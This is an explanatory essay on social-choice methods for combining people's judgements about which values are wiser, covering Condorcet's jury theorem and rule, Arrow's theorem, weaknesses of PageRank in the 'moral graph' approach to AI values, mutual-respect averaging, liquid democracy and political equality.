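If people are asked which value they live by, the result records their failings along with their ideals, because everyone who admires openness but haggles like Tom counts in favour of haggling. Asking which value is wiser avoids this, but people may call a value wise because it sounds noble, whereas they usually have a fair idea of what they would do for an extra $100.

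### What a single favourite hides

Counting only people's favourites, and ignoring their views of the other options, can change which option wins. *Optimal Group Decisions* (Young, 1994) gives an example of this with 21 voters and three options.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | B | C | A |
| 7 | A | C | B |
| 6 | C | B | A |
| 1 | A | B | C |

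In a plurality vote, A wins with eight votes, B gets seven and C comes last with six. But 13 of the 21 voters prefer C to A, and 13 prefer C to B. C is therefore a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option head-to-head. A loses to both B and C, so the plurality vote reverses the head-to-head ranking.

This is a good reason not to ask for a single favourite, but not a reason to avoid elections. If voters rank all the options, the organisers can work out every comparison from the ballots, as the Habermas Machine does with its participants' rankings. Ranking 85 values is impractical, so in that case it makes sense to ask each person about a few pairs.

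### Comparisons as evidence

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, offered a more ambitious reason to count comparisons. As Young (1988) reconstructs his argument in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, voters are trying to judge which option is best for society but sometimes make mistakes. Each vote is therefore unreliable evidence, and a good voting rule picks the answer that best fits the evidence.

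Even a narrow majority can be strong evidence that the option it chose is better. Suppose 100 people choose between A and B, each has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the better one, and A wins by 55 votes to 45. That result is about 58 times as likely if A is better as if B is.

Condorcet's jury theorem says that if judges decide independently, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority is more likely to be right the more judges there are. With enough judges it is almost certain to be right. For 11 judges, the chance of a correct majority is

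the sum, for *k* from 6 to 11, of C(11, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(11 − *k*)

where *p* is each judge's chance of being right and C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges out of 11. If *p* is 60 per cent, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. If *p* is 40 per cent, it is right only about 25 per cent of the time, and adding more judges makes it worse.

The theorem also fails if something misleads many judges at once. Secret ballots do not prevent this. People who never influence one another may still share evidence and ways of thinking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains.

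Suppose people judge pairs of values by reading a story about each pair, and 30 per cent of the stories are misleading. They are right 40 per cent of the time about the misleading stories and 68.6 per cent of the time about the others, so their average accuracy is still 60 per cent. The table shows how often a majority would be right.

| | One judge | 11 judges | A huge crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges make independent mistakes | 60% | 75% | Nearly 100% |
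| 30 per cent of stories mislead | 60% | 71% | 70% |

A huge crowd gets nearly every misleading story wrong and nearly every other story right, so it can't do better than 70 per cent. The 11 judges do slightly better because a small group sometimes gets a misleading story right by luck.

This problem may well have affected the moral graph trial, because GPT-4 wrote all the stories. Recruiting thousands more people to read the same stories would not solve the problem. Having several writers produce stories about each pair, in both directions, would be more useful.

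The jury theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, and some people doubt that moral questions have one. But the answer doesn't have to be independent of all human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a standard a society has constructed would be enough, as long as it was settled before the group decided. Klingefjord and colleagues' definition of "wiser" might also provide a correct answer, because it is partly a psychological question whether someone who has learned to deal openly still needs a separate concern for price. But the answer could differ from person to person, and then there would be no single fact for the crowd to discover.

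Even if there is a correct answer, nobody knows whether people are right more than half the time about which value is wiser. Their accuracy may depend on which values they compare. When Boom and colleagues had people sort moral reasons, they followed Kohlberg's order only at the lower stages. If people judge values in the same way, a large group will be good at rejecting poor values but little better than chance at choosing among the best. Klingefjord and colleagues are looking for the wisest values, so they need people to be good at choosing among the best.

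### When no value beats all the others

Condorcet also discovered that majority comparisons can form a cycle, in which each option loses to another. In one of his examples, with policies added by Young, 60 people judge how best to reduce crime. They prefer hiring more police to longer prison sentences by 33 to 27, longer sentences to training for ex-convicts by 42 to 18, and training to hiring more police by 35 to 25.

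Condorcet's solution is to choose the ranking most likely to be correct given all the votes. If each voter has the same better-than-even chance of judging each pair correctly, this is the ranking that matches the most individual comparisons. "Sentences, training, police" matches 42 + 35 + 27 = 104, and the runner-up, "police, sentences, training", matches 100. If voters are right 60 per cent of the time, the first ranking is about five times as likely to be correct as the second. With three options, the rule amounts to ignoring the narrowest victory in the cycle, here 33 to 27.

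This calculation assumes that a voter's judgements about different pairs are independent, which is unrealistic because someone who dislikes prisons will probably vote against them in more than one comparison. The option most likely to be best also may not come first in the most likely ranking. Young notes in the earlier paper that Jean-Charles de Borda's rule, which scores each option by its total votes across all its comparisons, sometimes identifies the best option more accurately.

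People who don't believe in correct answers can still use Condorcet's rule. In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny looked for the fairest compromise between voters' rankings. He measured the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs they put in a different order. His compromise was the ranking with the smallest total distance from the voters' own, which is also the ranking that Condorcet's rule selects. So a sceptic can accept the result as the least disagreeable compromise, even if a moral realist considers it the best estimate of the truth.

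### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions that people might reasonably want. First, if everyone ranks X above Y, the group should too. Second, the group's order of X and Y should depend only on how people rank those two. Third, no single person should always get their way.

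Arrow's theorem does not show that collective values are impossible or that all voting methods are equally bad, though people sometimes read it that way. Its second condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is very demanding. Young suggests a weaker version, in which removing options from the top or bottom of the group's ranking must not change the order of the rest. Condorcet's rule meets this weaker condition. Young reports that it is the only rule that does so while also satisfying unanimity, treating all voters alike and all options alike, and preserving the ranking when two groups that reached the same one merge.

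A group can also avoid Arrow's result by leaving some pairs unranked. For example, it could rank X above Y only when everybody does. That rule meets all three of Arrow's conditions, but a large group using it would rank hardly any pairs. The moral graph leaves pairs unranked to some extent, since many pairs of values have no arrow between them.

Klingefjord and colleagues think information about how values fit together may offer another way past the usual obstacles. They follow the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that social choice needs more information than people's preferences, but they leave their own argument for later work. Their interviews and stories collect such information, but within each context PageRank uses only the arrows. If most people find openness wiser than price, PageRank's result is the same whether they think openness takes proper account of price or simply like it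 more.

### How PageRank can choose the wrong winner

PageRank doesn't even meet Young's weaker condition. Suppose most of Tom's relatives find reliability wiser than getting a fair price. Most also find openness wiser than reliability, and generosity wiser than reliability, and they make no other comparisons. With the same method of calculation as before, the scores are:

| Value | All four values | Without fair price |
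|---|---|---|
| Fair price | 0.156 | – |
| Reliability | 0.288 | 0.260 |
| Openness | 0.278 | 0.370 |
| Generosity | 0.278 | 0.370 |

Reliability wins even though majorities found openness and generosity wiser. Fair price passes all its support to reliability, but reliability splits its own support between openness and generosity. If nobody had mentioned fair price, the least wise of the four values, reliability would have come last.

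Someone could exploit this to promote a favourite value by submitting several bad ones that people will judge less wise. Young describes a similar trick against Borda's rule, in which strategists introduce weak options to change the order of the serious ones. Klingefjord and colleagues merge cards that express the same value, but a deliberately worse value would not count as a duplicate. They say they designed their process to withstand slogans from well-meaning participants, and that malicious participants will require other measures.

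Researchers could easily reduce this problem by choosing only among values that no majority has found less wise than another. A graph without cycles always has at least one such value. Here, that would leave openness and generosity, and researchers could ask people to compare the two.

Cycles cause a different distortion. In *Power in Liquid Democracy*, Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues (2026) point out that PageRank counts every visit its imaginary wanderer makes, so options in a cycle gain repeatedly from the same wanderer. At the usual damping factor, each option in a cycle of three with no arrows leading out scores about 2.6 times what it would if only the first visit counted. Klingefjord and colleagues avoided the problem by ignoring the arrows in their one cycle.

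### Values with no order

Some values may be impossible to rank by wisdom. A father torn between encouraging his son's curiosity and keeping the peace at home might think that neither value is wiser. But the two needn't be equally wise. If they were, slightly improving one should make him prefer it, but he would probably still be torn.

Majority comparisons can produce a spurious order in such cases. If 15 people have no real view about a pair and answer yes or no at random, at least eight will say yes half the time, which is enough for an arrow. Requiring 12 out of 15 would reduce the chance to under 2 per cent, but it would also remove some arrows that reflect real but less widely shared judgements. Offering "not sure" as an answer also helps, if people are willing to use it.

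Klingefjord and colleagues say they left out a recommendation about 4 per cent of the time because a conflict remained. An AI system would then have to use its discretion. Leaving out a recommendation is more honest than forcing an order, but PageRank still gives every value a score. Anyone who reads the scores as a complete ranking will place curiosity above or below a peaceful home, even though nobody has found either one wiser.

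### Giving more weight to better judges

So far, every judge has counted equally. If some people are known to judge better, equal votes are not the most accurate method. Young imagines a central bank whose five members vote on interest rates. Two have been right 90 per cent of the time, and the other three 60 per cent. The most accurate rule weights each member's vote by

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the member's chance of being right. Each of the better judges then gets about 5.4 times the weight of each of the others. If their mistakes are independent, the weighted vote is right about 93 per cent of the time. One of the better judges alone would be right 90 per cent of the time, and a vote with equal weights about 88 per cent.

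People can judge central bankers by their track records because inflation eventually shows who was right. Moral judges have no such record, so people have to rely on their opinions of one another, as two older methods do openly.

#### Averaging by mutual respect

Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner developed a method in which people repeatedly adjust their views towards those of people they respect. Each person divides a total weight of 1 among the members of the group, including themselves, then replaces their own figure with the weighted average of everyone's. The method uses a mathematical model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect* (Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan, 2012) explains the method and its problems.

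Suppose Tom's family decides that a seller who backs out of a deal should compensate the buyer. Tom thinks $20 is fair and Anna thinks $80. Tom gives his own opinion a weight of 0.6 and Anna's 0.4. Anna gives hers 0.8 and Tom's 0.2. After one round:

Tom: 0.6 × $20 + 0.4 × $80 = $44

Anna: 0.2 × $20 + 0.8 × $80 = $68

They then average the new figures using the same weights, which takes Tom to $53.60 and Anna to $63.20. The gap shrinks by 60 per cent each time, and they approach agreement at $60. Anna has twice as much influence on the outcome as Tom because he gives her twice as much weight as she gives him.

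Under this method, stubborn people have more influence over the result. If Tom gave Anna a weight of only 0.1, they would settle on $40. If he gave her none, she would gradually come down to his $20.

Tom and Anna also have no clear reason to repeat the averaging. After the first round, Tom has already taken Anna's opinion into account, and he learns nothing new about compensation from her change of mind. Lehrer and Wagner suggest that later rounds could reflect how good people are at recognising good judges, then at recognising people who recognise them, and so on. Martini and colleagues reply that people can't keep track of such assessments for long and become less reliable at making them. Much the same objection applies to PageRank when it passes support along several arrows.

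Martini and colleagues think the method works better when there is no fact to discover, as when friends choose a restaurant. The weights can then express how much people care about one another, and the friends repeat the averaging because they want to agree. If one of them keeps asking for Thai food, the others learn that it matters a lot to her. They count some disagreements about ethical values as cases of this kind, though they allow that people who believe in moral facts will want other examples.

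This is a reasonable defence of the method as a way for friends to accommodate one another. It does not help if Tom gives weight to Anna's view because he thinks she is wiser. In that case he wants to know whether her view is better, not how strongly she holds it, and the objections to repeated averaging apply again.

#### Lending someone a vote

Tom could also let Anna vote on his behalf. In delegated voting, often called liquid democracy, people can vote directly or give their vote to someone else, who can pass it on with any other votes they have received. Anyone can take back their vote and use it themselves.

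Delegating votes to a better judge can make a group less accurate, because the group loses the benefit of combining many independent judgements. If 11 relatives vote independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. If they all give their votes to an aunt who is right 70 per cent of the time, the family is right only 70 per cent of the time.

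Researchers judge delegation by two tests, which *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026) calls "do no harm" (it never does noticeably worse than direct voting) and "positive gain" (it sometimes does better). Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia found that no method in which people choose delegates using only local information can guarantee an improvement without risking harm. According to *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* (2022), they also found that centrally limiting each delegate's power would make delegation at least as accurate as direct voting.

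Later results are more encouraging. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021) describes three models of how people delegate that pass both tests. A model passes if delegation raises average competence by a fixed amount and the largest number of votes anyone holds grows more slowly than the population. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) reports that power stays sufficiently spread out when people choose delegates independently, with only a mild preference for better judges. Real people may not choose independently, because they hear about the same few celebrities.

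Power does seem to become concentrated among some delegates in practice. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) cites a study by Hall and Miyazaki of about 1,700 proposals in 18 online organisations, where some delegates had amassed considerable voting power. In *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015), Kling, Kunegis and colleagues studied Germany's Pirate Party, which ran the world's largest online platform for delegated voting at the time. They found that some members had enough delegated votes to be very powerful in theory, but often voted with the majority. Kling and colleagues conclude that these members used their power wisely, but voting with the majority is weak evidence of wisdom, and a delegate who usually does so may still decide an important vote.

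Grossi and colleagues argue that critics overestimate this danger because people can suspend a delegation by voting themselves. If everyone has a 50 per cent chance of delegating on a given issue, a chain of ten people leading to Anna adds less than one vote to her expected total, because anyone who votes themselves also cuts off everyone behind them in the chain. But if 1,000 people delegate directly to her, she can still expect about 500 extra votes. The freedom to suspend a delegation therefore limits the votes people gain through long chains much more than the votes they gain from many direct delegations.

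Unlike either of these methods, judging values directly lets Tom accept Anna's value as wiser without trusting her about anything else or giving her his vote on, for example, next year's family holiday.

### The objection from political equality

A vote gives Tom as much say as Anna even if the whole family finds her wiser. Many people think this is the point of voting. Tom has to live under the family's rules too, and his claim to a say in them does not depend on how wise his relatives think he is. On this view, he would have a complaint if others imposed a rule on him, even a better one.

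The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a strong version of this view, in which excluding people from a democratic decision is unfair even if they are clearly incompetent, because everyone has a right to an equal opportunity for influence. The philosopher David Estlund takes a more moderate position. He grants that some people judge political questions better than others, but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so anyone left out could reasonably object to being ruled by the rest. This argument is especially persuasive for questions about values, because people lack moral track records.

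Defenders of the moral graph can reply that it ranks values, not people. Anyone can submit a value, and each person's answer about a story counts once. If Anna's value wins, she gets no extra power, and Tom may have helped it win. The objection applies more strongly to delegated voting and averaging by respect, because people lose influence over the result if others think little of their judgement. Defenders of delegated voting can reply that Tom chose to lend his vote and can take it back.

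This reply answers the charge that the moral graph creates a ruling class of the wise, but it doesn't show that people have equal influence. An arrow leading out of a high-scoring value redirects far more support than one leading out of an obscure value, so the people who happen to read the story behind the first arrow have more influence. The number of people who hold a value also doesn't count. If 300 out of 500 people live by a value, but ten out of 15 judges decide that a value hardly anyone lives by is wiser, those ten can put the rare value ahead of the common one.

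That may be acceptable if the aim is to find good advice, but it is harder to accept if the result binds the 300, some of whom may have organised their lives around the value that lost. They could fairly ask why those ten people had more say than they did.

A group could use comparisons to draft a proposal and an equal vote to decide whether to adopt it. Everyone would have the same power to reject the draft, which could still contain values that few people had thought of beforehand. The vote would have to offer real alternatives, including keeping the present arrangement, or it would give people little control. An equal vote also wouldn't protect a minority from a majority that wanted to treat it badly, so there should probably be some matters that neither method can decide.

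### Which method suits which decision?

An equal vote is best when people have conflicting interests and one side must lose, as when a city decides whose street gets the new bus depot. If there are more than two options, the voters should rank them. Their rankings will show whether one option beats each of the others, and Condorcet's rule can deal with cycles.

Comparative judgements about wisdom are more useful when people share an aim but are unsure how to achieve it, and could recognise a good answer they wouldn't have thought of. Guidance for nurses, or for a chatbot that advises worried parents, might fit this description. Such guidance can also recommend different values in different contexts and leave some choices open. But researchers should not use PageRank to overrule a direct majority.

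Delegated voting suits a large organisation that makes many decisions, if members know one another's records and the rules limit how many votes anyone can hold. It is a poor way to choose basic values, because members would defer to their delegates on the same questions they should use to choose those delegates. Averaging by mutual respect is best kept for small groups who care about one another and need a number. Tom's family could use it to set the compensation for broken deals, as long as nobody tells Tom in advance that being stubborn would give him more influence.
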